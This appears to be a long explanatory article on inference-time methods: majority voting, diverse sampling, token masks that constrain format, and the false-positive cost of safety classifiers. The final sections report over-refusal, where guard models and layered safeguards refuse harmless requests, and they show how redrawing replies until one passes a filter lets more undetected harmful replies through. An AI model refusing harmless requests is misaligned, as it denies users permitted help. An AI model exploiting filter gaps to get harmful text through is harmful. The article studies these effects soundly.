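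Diversity among a model's solutions also affects how much voting helps. On GSM8K, voting improved the original Olmo model's accuracy by 24% and the Think model's by only 0.4%. Much of this gap could be a ceiling effect, since Think was already right 93% of the time. A comparison on algebra avoids this problem because both versions tested solved about 49% of the problems in one attempt. Voting raised accuracy by 15% for the version with twice as much diversity among its correct answers, and by 7% for the other.

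*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines voting with scoring. The method repeatedly draws random groups of candidates from one pool, picks the highest-scoring candidate in each group, and returns the final answer picked most often. If best-of-n returns the right answer 45% of the time and each of three wrong answers about 18% of the time, a single run is wrong more often than right, but the most common result is right. The method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model. It also makes repeated runs agree more often, which is useful for arithmetic but a drawback for fiction.

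Open-ended answers rarely match word for word, so consensus rules for text, such as minimum Bayes risk decoding in translation, pick the candidate most similar to the others. In *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025) compared a consensus rule for programs with a method that also rewards distinctiveness. In the second method, a model writes an instruction that each of ten candidate programs would satisfy. Program A beats program B if replacing the user's request with B's instruction lowers A's probability more than replacing it with A's instruction lowers B's. The method combines these wins with a measure of how well each program fits all the instructions. It was more accurate than the consensus rule in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, so the most typical program was often not the best choice.

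### Minority tastes

Reward models usually pool the preferences of many people. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, and the reference model writes each kind half the time. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly rates A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. Best-of-16 then returns a B only when all 16 samples are B, about once in 65,000 prompts, so the preference of a modest majority determines almost every answer. Karouzos and colleagues cite a similar finding for training, where a single reward can make a majority's preference almost totally dominant.

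In this example, soft selection with λ = 1 and many candidates returns A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, matching the proportions of people who prefer each. But because the choice doesn't depend on who is asking, only 52% of people would get the kind they prefer, compared with 60% when best-of-n gives everyone an A. A developer who cares about average satisfaction would choose best-of-n, while one who objects to never giving the minority what they prefer would choose soft selection.

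A scorer trained for a specific audience can avoid this trade-off. Wiliński and colleagues trained separate scorers for adults and children, and used each to pick from a pool of 16 answers. The selected answers won 54.1% of untied comparisons for adults and 62.7% for children. The adult result is compatible with no improvement, because its 95% confidence interval (48.8% to 59.3%) includes 50%.

Pooled preferences may also undervalue unusual writing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a *typicality bias*, in which people who compare answers systematically prefer familiar text. A reward model that learns this preference would give an original poem a lower score, even when the reader wants originality.

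### Choosing a varied set

A system that shows several answers can score the whole set instead of each answer separately. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) does this with a *determinantal point process*, a probability distribution that favors sets whose members are both good and dissimilar. For two answers with qualities q₁ and q₂ and cosine similarity c, the probability of choosing the pair is proportional to

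q₁ × q₂ × (1 − c²)

For example, a pool might contain two A answers of quality 1 and one B answer of quality 0.5. The As have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.2 to the B. The pair of As gets a weight of 0.10 and each mixed pair gets 0.48, so the system shows a mixed pair 91% of the time. A mixed pair has an average quality of 0.75, compared with 1 for the two As.

The paper's method, *PoolDPP*, draws a pool and applies this rule to sets of any chosen size. It measures each answer's quality by the language model's probability for it, raised to the power 1/T, so a higher T gives more weight to variety. If the qualities above are for T = 1, lowering T to 0.25 reduces the B's quality to 0.06, and the system shows two As 45% of the time. *D5P4* (2026) applies a similar rule during generation, in language models that refine a whole text over several passes. Without the similarity term,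 its rule keeps the highest-scoring candidates.

On open-ended writing, PoolDPP offered better trade-offs between quality and diversity. On GSM8K, it raised diversity while the chance that the set contained a correct solution changed by no more than 0.01. That measure needs only one correct solution, so it can stay the same even if more of the other solutions are wrong. The embeddings also only weakly separated correct from incorrect reasoning, so they do little to help the method tell a different correct solution from a mistaken one.

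## What does forbidding some tokens do to the rest of the text?

Best-of-n and majority voting compare finished answers, whereas a token mask acts while the model is still generating one. At each step, the mask sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest. The software then draws a token, and the model continues from it.

A mask of this kind checks whether a valid answer is still possible after each token, but not how likely the model is to produce one. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the first is `a` with probability 0.6 or `b` with probability 0.4. Without the mask, the model gives a valid ending 10% of the time after `a` and 90% of the time after `b`. Both first tokens can lead to a valid answer, so the mask allows both, and 60% of answers still start with `a`. The mask then forces a valid ending.

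Exact conditioning instead keeps the relative probabilities of complete valid answers. Without a mask, the model produces *a* followed by a valid ending 6% of the time and *b* followed by a valid ending 36% of the time. The share of *a* among valid answers is therefore 0.06/0.42, or 14%.

| Complete answer | Reference model | Token mask | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, valid ending | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
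| b, valid ending | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| a, invalid ending | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| b, invalid ending | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

If b with a valid ending is the only correct answer, the mask raises accuracy from 36% to 40%. Throwing away invalid answers and drawing again would raise it to 86%. The mask can therefore look mildly useful compared with no mask, but very harmful compared with redrawing.

Alpay and Senturk (*Attention Meets Reachability*, 2026) prove the difference with a similar example, in which a mask produces b 40% of the time and exact conditioning produces it about 6% of the time. To match exact conditioning, the software would have to multiply each next token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then complete the text validly. A mask treats that chance as one whenever it is above zero.

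*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this in real code. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine learning library, wants the rank of a matrix. The model's most likely completion, at 57%, is `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has. The correct function, `linalg.matrix_rank`, comes second at 19%. The mask can't forbid "matrix" as a first token because other valid functions start with it. Once "matrix_" is in the text, the mask blocks "rank", and most of the probability moves to `matrix_power`, which does something else. The probability of `matrix_power` rises from 0.2% to 58%, while the correct function stays at about 20%.

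### How the distortion adds up

If the allowed tokens have a total probability of α at some step, the mask moves the next-token distribution by −ln α nats. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show that the KL divergence for a whole answer of T tokens is the sum of these amounts, averaged over the answers the masked model produces:

KL = E[−ln α₁ − ln α₂ − … − ln α_T]

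In the two-token example, the mask forbids nothing at the first step. At the second step, it moves the distribution by 2.30 nats after a and 0.11 nats after b, for an average of 1.42 nats. Exact conditioning moves the distribution by −ln 0.42, or 0.87 nats, the least possible for any method that never returns an invalid answer.

A mask that leaves 95% of the probability at every step moves the distribution by only about 0.05 nats per token, but this adds up to 26 nats over 500 tokens. Best-of-1,024 sampling moves the distribution by at most 5.93 nats.

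A mask can produce a large total without favoring the wrong answers. It divides each valid answer's original probability by the product of the α values along that answer. If the product is the same for every valid answer, their relative probabilities don't change, and the result equals exact conditioning. For example, every JSON object must start with an opening brace. If the model would have started with a brace only 1% of the time, forcing one adds 4.6 nats to the total for every valid answer.

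### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Top-k and top-p sampling are token masks that forbid tokens based on the model's own probabilities. Developers use them because rare mistakes become likely in a long text. If 1% of the probability at each step belongs to tokens that make no sense, a 500-token answer has a 99% chance of including at least one. The model then continues from that token, which can spoil everything after it. Removing unlikely tokens makes text more coherent, but it also removes unusual words that would have been fine, so answers vary less.

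Top-k keeps the same number of tokens however spread out the probabilities are. With k = 50, it keeps 49 poor alternatives when only one word fits, and may discard hundreds of good ones when the next word is a person's name. Top-p adapts better because it keeps more tokens when the probabilities are spread out. It also limits the distortion added at each step, to at most 0.11 nats when p = 0.9.

*Min-p sampling* keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. In the earlier example of "The sky is", "blue" had a probability of 0.60, so a fraction of 0.1 sets the minimum at 0.06 and drops only "falling", at 0.05. Like top-p, min-p keeps few tokens when a few have most of the probability. But a small change in the fraction can greatly change how many tokens it keeps. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.1 and 100 others have 0.009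 each. A fraction of 0.1 keeps only the most likely token, while a fraction of 0.08 keeps all 101. Top-p with p = 0.9 would keep 90.

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, reported that the method improved both quality and variety, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch disputed this in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025). They found that the original paper's human evaluation omitted some of the collected data and used statistical tests incorrectly. When they analyzed the full data, they found no advantage over older methods in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. On automatic benchmarks, min-p's lead disappeared once they tested the same number of settings for each method. Trying more settings raises a method's best score partly by luck, much as drawing more answers raises the best proxy score. Given this critique, min-p is still a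 reasonable option, but there isn't good evidence that it beats a well-tuned top-p.

### Does a required format make answers worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that requiring JSON or another strict format could hurt models on reasoning tasks but help them on classification. A JSON mode clearly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset, perhaps because it limited the possible answers. When models answered freely and then converted the answer to the required format, most did about as well as with no format.

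Reddy and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave the MATH-500 problems to six models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families. The required format was JSON with a list of reasoning steps followed by an answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model size (parameters) | No format | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
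|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
| 8 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

The request lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and the mask lowered them by another 9.4 to 27.6. However, these scores count a correct answer even if its JSON is broken. In a separate test that required answers to be both correct and valid, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% with the request alone and 47.6% with the mask. For software that can't read broken JSON, the mask made almost no difference. If both tests used the same prompt, about a quarter of the model's answers with the request alone were correct but in broken JSON, and the mask turned nearly all of those into wrong answers.

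One reason may be that the format leaves too little room to reason. In another of Reddy and colleagues' examples, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 by filling in a single answer field. With a mask it wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14. Exact conditioning wouldn't fix this, because every valid answer starts with the same fixed characters, and after them the model itself gives 27 a higher probability than 14.

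Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about masks. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by only 1.6 more. Masks raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%, but barely changed accuracy.

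The two papers' results are closer on their most similar test, competition maths in JSON. Lee and colleagues' models lost an average of 6.6 points on it when asked for JSON and another 4.3 when the mask was applied, although the mask's effect ranged from a small gain to a loss of 10.9 points. The models and formats also differed between the papers. Lee and colleagues' formats gave the model one free-text field for its reasoning, which may be less restrictive than a list of separate steps.

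Lee and colleagues also found that 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the same model's free answers. The median reduction across all pairs was 162 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when their length changed a lot, and this was equally true with and without a mask. A format request may therefore make answers worse by changing how the model works through the problem, often by shortening the work.

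Newer commercial models were less affected. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing on average when asked for a format, and did better on the logic puzzles. But when a mask forced GPT-5.4 nano to follow an XML grammar, its maths accuracy fell from 88.9% to 29.5%, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." JSON masks caused no such problem, and the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML grammar. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained the newer model for structured output mainly in JSON.

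### When masks help

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masks get blamed for losses that come from the prompt and the format. They prove that if the prompt and the reasoning are fixed, a mask never lowers the probability of a valid correct answer, because that probability is divided by α, which is never more than one. In the two-token example, the probability of b with a valid ending rises from 0.36 to 0.40, but the probability of a with a valid ending rises from 0.06 to 0.60. The theorem doesn't limit how much probability wrong answers gain. It also doesn't cover masks applied to the reasoning itself, whose effect the paper calls indeterminate.

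Nguyen and colleagues compared the outputs of eleven open models with and without a mask under the same prompt. Masks gave equal or better scores in almost every case, with some large gains. For example, Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on the GSM8K school maths problems when a mask enforced JSON, because almost none of its unmasked answers counted as valid. The scoring rejected even correct JSON if it was inside a Markdown code block, although most software could easily extract it, so some of these gains probably come more from the scoring than from the mask.

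The more convincing gains came from masks that used knowledge of the task. In one test, models had to join the last letters of four names. A mask that enforced only the format left Llama 3 8B's accuracy at 53.6%, but one that also required exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one case, the model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". The four-letter mask didn't allow the answer to end there, so the model added the missing "a".

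Masks that shaped the reasoning had mixed effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.6 points on problems from AIME 2026, a hard maths competition. Models could also score much lower when they had to reason inside JSON than when they reasoned freely. On the four-letter task, Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% when the mask covered both reasoning and answer, and 65.2% when it covered only the answer. For Qwen3.5-27B, the difference was just 2.4 points.

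A mask can also stop a model from inventing names. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, studied programs that refer to things that don't exist. In one set of 90 database queries, every query named a missing column when the model could write any name. Their system updates the list of allowed names as the program grows, so later lines can use only names that exist. It raised the share of database queries with correct results from 76% to 100%, and it slowed generation by an average of 17% compared with no mask.

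That guarantee covers only whether a name exists. A query that names a nonexistent column fails visibly, but one that names the wrong existing column returns a plausible result. On harder tasks, a mask could therefore replace errors that developers notice with errors they don't.

### Banned words and copied text

A blocklist forbids particular words or names regardless of why someone needs them. In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it couldn't write the name "David Mayer". Its replies broke off with an error message, even when the question was harmless. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name. Users found that several other names also stopped replies, including those of Jonathan Turley, a law professor, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier made false claims about both men. A filter on a full name also affects everyone else who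 shares it.

A reply that breaks off at least shows the user that something has gone wrong, whereas a token mask would have let the text continue. If "Mayer" consisted of the tokens "May" and "er", blocking only "er" could produce a different surname, just as the PyTorch mask produced the wrong function.

Forbidding the obvious word can make a model less accurate. In a small experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked four Qwen models to label film reviews as positive or negative, but forbade both words and allowed ten substitutes such as "good" and "disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The prompt still told the models to answer with the forbidden words, so listing the substitutes there might have made the drop smaller.

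Developers also use masks to prevent verbatim copying from training data. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any token that would complete a run of words found in the training data. It stopped exact copies, but the models still produced close ones with small changes in spelling or punctuation, so the filter did little to protect private or copyrighted text. It could also interfere with legitimate quotation, since someone who asks for the exact wording of a law may receive a slightly altered version.

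### Getting closer to exact conditioning

The simplest repair is to generate answers without a mask until one is valid. This samples exactly from the model's distribution over valid answers, and in the two-token example it takes 2.4 draws on average. But if a model produces valid output 0.2% of the time, as Gemma 2 9B did with JSON, it would take about 500 draws.

*Grammar-aligned decoding*, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims for the same result with fewer wasted draws. The software records how much of the probability led to forbidden tokens and uses this to adjust later draws. In the two-token example, the first draw has a 60% chance of starting with *a*, as with an ordinary mask. If it does, the software records that 90% of what follows *a* is invalid and cuts the weight of *a* from 0.6 to 0.06. The next draw then has only a 13% chance of starting with *a*. After the software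 has tried *b* as well, that chance settles at 14%. Early draws remain distorted, so the method suits developers who need many samples from the same prompt better than those who need one.

AdapTrack makes the correction within a single answer. If much of the probability after a token falls on forbidden continuations, it may go back and choose a different token. In the two-token example, an answer that starts with "a" keeps that token only 22% of the time. Over all possible paths, the method ends up with "a" in exactly one answer out of seven, the same share as under exact conditioning. In the PyTorch example, it cuts the probability of starting with "matrix" from 60% to 0.55%.

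Li and colleagues report relative improvements over an ordinary mask of up to 361% on artificial tests of library functions and 39% on real code that uses them. On two general sets of programming problems, the best gains were 8% and 6%. Going back wastes tokens the model has already generated, although short steps back were enough in the library tests.

Such methods can correct only the distortion that the mask itself causes. Lee and colleagues didn't test them, but argue that they can't help much with format requirements, because the masks in their experiments did little harm beyond what asking for the format had already done.

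### Drafting before formatting

Another fix is to let the model draft an answer freely, then have it convert the draft to the required format under a mask. With the draft in its context, the model gives more probability to valid tokens, so the mask removes less of it. On GSM8K, Reddy and colleagues found that drafting first raised the accuracy of answers in enforced JSON from 15.2% to 39.0% for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

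On the harder MATH-500 problems, drafting raised the largest model's score from 47.6% to 58.6%, still well below the 76.0% it scored when answering freely. In four smaller models, conversion kept a correct draft correct only 73% to 84% of the time and almost never fixed a wrong one. Drafting took 13% longer than masking alone for the 7-billion-parameter model and 36% longer for the 1-billion-parameter model. Drafting kept some of its benefit when both methods had the same total number of tokens.

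Lee and colleagues tested a similar method in which the first request doesn't mention the format. It significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons, by an average of 6.8 points, and reduced it in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting models think in a hidden scratchpad before a formatted answer gave larger average gains but reduced accuracy in 11 comparisons. The scratchpad also didn't restore the quality of writing in LaTeX, whereas a second pass recovered much of the loss for most models.

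Developers can avoid the second pass by leaving the model's reasoning free and applying the mask only to the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues did this by waiting until the model tried to end its text, which added fewer than 15 tokens. On GSM8K, this method scored highest or tied for highest with all nine models they tested. But when Reddy and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500, masking only the answer lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 51.2%, while passing the model's draft to a second small model for formatting kept it at 62.6%.

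## What do safety classifiers cost harmless requests?

A token mask follows a fixed rule, but a safety classifier has to sort text by its meaning, so it sometimes flags a harmless request and the person gets no answer. Customers often can't avoid these errors. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models sold through a programming interface have some safety mechanism built in, such as filters on requests and replies.

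### Where the classifier sits

An *input classifier* checks the request before the model replies, so it has to predict from the request what the reply would contain. An *output classifier* checks the reply, sometimes without the request. An *exchange classifier* checks the reply together with the request.

Classifiers also differ in when they check. Many check only the finished reply, while a *streaming* classifier checks it as the model writes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that sends the request to the model and the classifier at the same time. If the request passes, the classifier rates each new token of the reply as safe, unsafe or possibly controversial, and the system can stop the reply partway through.

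A classifier that checks a reply repeatedly as it streams has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it checks a 500-token reply every ten tokens and wrongly flags harmless text in 0.1% of checks. If the errors were independent, it would stop 4.9% of harmless replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) address this problem when training a probe for Anthropic's Claude models. They average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't end a reply, and heavily penalise any confident flag on a harmless exchange.

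### Thresholds and rare harms

Suppose a missed harmful request does damage M and a blocked harmless one does damage F. If the classifier's score p is an accurate probability of harm, blocking does less expected damage when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

A developer who considers missing a harmful request 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one should block every request that the classifier scores as more than 1% likely to be harmful. Just above that threshold, about 99 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless.

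M. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, set a limit on the share of harmful requests that the filter misses, then let through as many harmless ones as possible within that limit. They point out that deployed detectors often give only a yes-or-no flag or a coarse severity level, which leaves customers little or no ability to adjust the threshold.

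A classifier that flags nothing has a false-positive rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a classifier is good. In tests for *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other detectors rejected one and three. But Llama Guard also stopped more attacks, and the paper attributes the other detectors' low rates to more permissive rules.

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so most of the requests a classifier flags can be harmless even if its false-positive rate is low. For example, suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. A classifier that detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag 90 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones.

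| | Requests | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Of the 5,085 flagged requests, 98% are harmless. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.09%. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add only ten correct flags.

### What still gets through

Redrawing replies until one passes a safety classifier can give users more harmful replies than refusing after the first flag. Suppose that for some prompt, 18% of the reference model's replies are harmless, 80% are harmful in a way the classifier detects, and 2% are harmful in a way it always misses. A system that refuses after a flag gives the user a harmful reply 2% of the time. Redrawing raises this to 10%, because only the harmless 18% and the undetected 2% can pass.

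The undetected share grows fivefold here because only 20% of replies pass. The increase is negligible when a prompt's replies are rarely flagged, but becomes large when most are. Refusing after three flagged replies would limit the undetected share to 4.9%.

A developer who checks the delivered replies with the same classifier that filtered them will find no harm at all. Translation researchers had this problem when they selected translations with one metric and evaluated them with a similar one. A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than two separate classifiers did. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's let fewer harmful replies through than using either alone, at the same refusal rate on a set of real conversations.

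### Two published systems

Anthropic has published unusually detailed data on the side effects of filters that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both versions of the filters made attempts to obtain dangerous information much less likely to succeed.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier trained on examples that a language model wrote from a list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The improved version raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The rise in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

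The January 2026 version has two stages. A linear probe screens every exchange with almost no extra compute because it reuses the main model's activations. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier scores the exchange too, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate many false positives because a flag there sends the exchange to the second classifier instead of causing a refusal.

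In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated. Computing costs rose by about 1%.

Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The paper's comparison is less dramatic because it shows the old design alongside three newer ones.

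| Design | Computing cost of the filter (old design = 100) | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

By this comparison, the final system refuses about a third fewer requests than the old design, and slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The two-stage design mainly reduced the compute needed. Much of the fall from 0.38% probably comes from differences in thresholds, models and ways of counting.

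The 0.05% includes any harmful requests that the system correctly flagged, so wrongful flags made up at most that share of traffic. The figure covers only a narrow set of subjects, and a filter that also screened for violence, fraud or sexual content would probably flag more.

### Requests, sessions and people

Even a low rate of false flags per request can add up over a long session. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, a session of 100 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9995^100). At 0.38% per request, the chance would be about 32%, though this figure is only illustrative because the 2025 test sampled conversations, not single requests. The increase matters for coding assistants and other agents, which can make hundreds of requests for one task.

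Flags aren't independent in practice, because they depend on the subject. Suppose the 0.05% average comes entirely from 1% of sessions, in which each request has a 5% chance of being flagged. With 100 requests per session, only about 1% of sessions are interrupted, instead of the 5% expected if flags were independent, but those sessions are interrupted five times on average. A toxicologist might therefore find the product unusable even though the developer sees the same average rate.

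Some of this clustering of wrongful refusals by topic results from how the classifiers are designed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first stage of OpenAI's system checks whether text relates to topics such as biology and sends what matches for closer inspection. The second stage can therefore wrongly flag harmless biology questions, while harmless poems never reach it. They also found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though all of them were set to refuse 0.1% of a general set of conversations. Two classifiers with the same average refusal rate can therefore refuse different people's harmless requests, and the rates can also differ between groups of writers.

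How often a classifier flags harmless requests also depends on the kind of requests it receives. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) tested five guard models (classifiers built to screen a chatbot's text) on requests it treated as harmless. Each flagged less than 1% of requests from Alpaca, a set of plain instructions, but between 5% and 15% of those from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. WildChat's creators did not label every prompt "safe", so some of those flags may have been correct. Even so, a developer who tested only on Alpaca would have badly underestimated how often the classifier would flag real users' requests.

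### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A classifier that relies too much on single words may flag a question about how to "kill" a computer process, an example given in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). That paper's guard model flagged 4.8% of harmless XSTest prompts. OR-Bench is another collection designed to provoke needless refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests and replies that the five guard models flagged in *PGuard*'s tests.

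| Guard model | XSTest requests | XSTest replies | OR-Bench requests | OR-Bench replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 12.9 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 10.5 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| WildGuard | 1.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 0.2 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 3.8 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Checking replies usually produced fewer false positives than checking requests, probably because a harmless answer clarifies an ambiguous question. PolyGuard's results on XSTest are a clear exception. The rankings also change between benchmarks. WildGuard has the lowest false positive rate on XSTest requests but nearly the highest on OR-Bench requests, so one benchmark is a poor basis for choosing a guard model. The two Qwen3Guard models ran in a strict mode that counts "controversial" as unsafe, which raises their rates.

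These tests measure the classifier alone. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (November 2026), Cognetti and Krishnamachari measured a classifier's effect on a model's answers. They used Jev, a model that returns a probability for any judgment a developer specifies, to guard a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tried 720 harmful prompts and XSTest's 250 harmless ones.

The first system blocked any request that Jev scored at 0.5 or more. The second blocked requests scoring 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3. For requests in between, the model answered and Jev then checked the reply. The last two rows of the table show the results after the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that each system refused 4% of harmless prompts.

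| System | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiers with reply check | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Input filter, adjusted | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Tiers with reply check, adjusted | 3.9% | 4.0% |

With its threshold raised to 0.765, the simple filter matched the tiered system's refusal rate and let through fewer harmful prompts, so the tiered system no longer looked like a good compromise. Adjusting all three of the tiered system's thresholds put it slightly ahead again, but that lead disappeared on new prompts. The researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the data, allowing at most 10% of harmless prompts to be refused. The best tiered version chosen this way no longer checked any replies, and both systems refused 14% of the harmless prompts in the remaining 40%.

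Checking replies cleared some harmless questions that the input filter had blocked. "What is suicide?" scored 0.59 on the input filter, but the model's answer scored only 0.03. The reply check also created new errors. A question about staging a massacre for a TV show passed the input filter, but Jev, which had to judge the answer without seeing the question, blocked it. Six of the 13 replies that the check blocked were safe.

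"Answered" here means only that neither Jev nor the model refused. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe, so the filter prevented somewhat less harm than the table suggests.

### From classifier to whole system

Jev scored very well on the 970 test prompts, 74% of which were harmful. Its average precision was 0.997, where 1 is perfect, and 97% of the prompts it blocked at a threshold of 0.5 were harmful. But if Jev kept the same error rates on traffic in which only 0.1% of requests were harmful, 99% of its flags would be wrong. The real figure should be lower because ordinary traffic contains fewer trick questions than XSTest, but we can't calculate it from accuracy on a test set.

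A filter's effect also depends on how the model would have responded without it. The unfiltered Qwen model already refused 193 of the 720 harmful prompts, so having a filter block them too achieved little. The model also refused three harmless prompts (1.2%), and the input filter blocked 24 others (9.6%), for a combined rate of 10.8%.

In general, if several safeguards each refuse some harmless requests, the combined rate lies between the highest single rate, when they all refuse the same requests, and the sum of the rates, when they never do. If they err independently, the combined rate is

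1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × …

where f₁, f₂ and so on are their separate rates. Five independent filters at 2% each would refuse 9.6% of harmless requests.

This range assumes that the safeguards don't affect one another, but they can. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and counted a refusal whether it came from a filter or the model. On 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the model alone refused 8%, and adding a guard model raised this to 26%. When each safeguard was tested separately, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them, but the full system refused 83%.

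No single safeguard had refused the extra 23 prompts. Two of the seven safeguards change the model's input instead of just checking it. One adds instructions that encourage refusal, and the other scrambles some characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a vote among the results. Together they led to refusals that neither had caused alone. The full system refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench.

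Few commercial products would use such a system, and Vicuna is a weak model by current standards, so the 83% figure is not a forecast for systems in use. The calibration problem applies more widely. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of four safeguards so that each would block only 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions. On the 100 sensitive-sounding prompts, one of these safeguards, a probe, raised the refusal rate 18 percentage points above the model's own.

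### Delay

Filters also delay replies they don't flag. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the system checks only finished replies, a user waits ten seconds for the first word of a 500-token answer. Checking every token removes most of that wait, but *SentGuard* (2026) points out that this takes one classifier call per token and that the classifier often has to judge incomplete text. *SentGuard* instead checks one sentence at a time. The model writes the next sentence while the classifier checks the last one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed.

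A separate guard model has to process the text itself, so it adds delay and memory use that grow in proportion to the conversation's length, according to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025). *PGuard* found that running a second large model as a guard could raise the total cost of serving a reply to 2.7 times that of the main model alone. The paper's own classifier, which uses the main model's activations, increased the time to the first token by at most 3.6%.

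### Refusals that explain nothing

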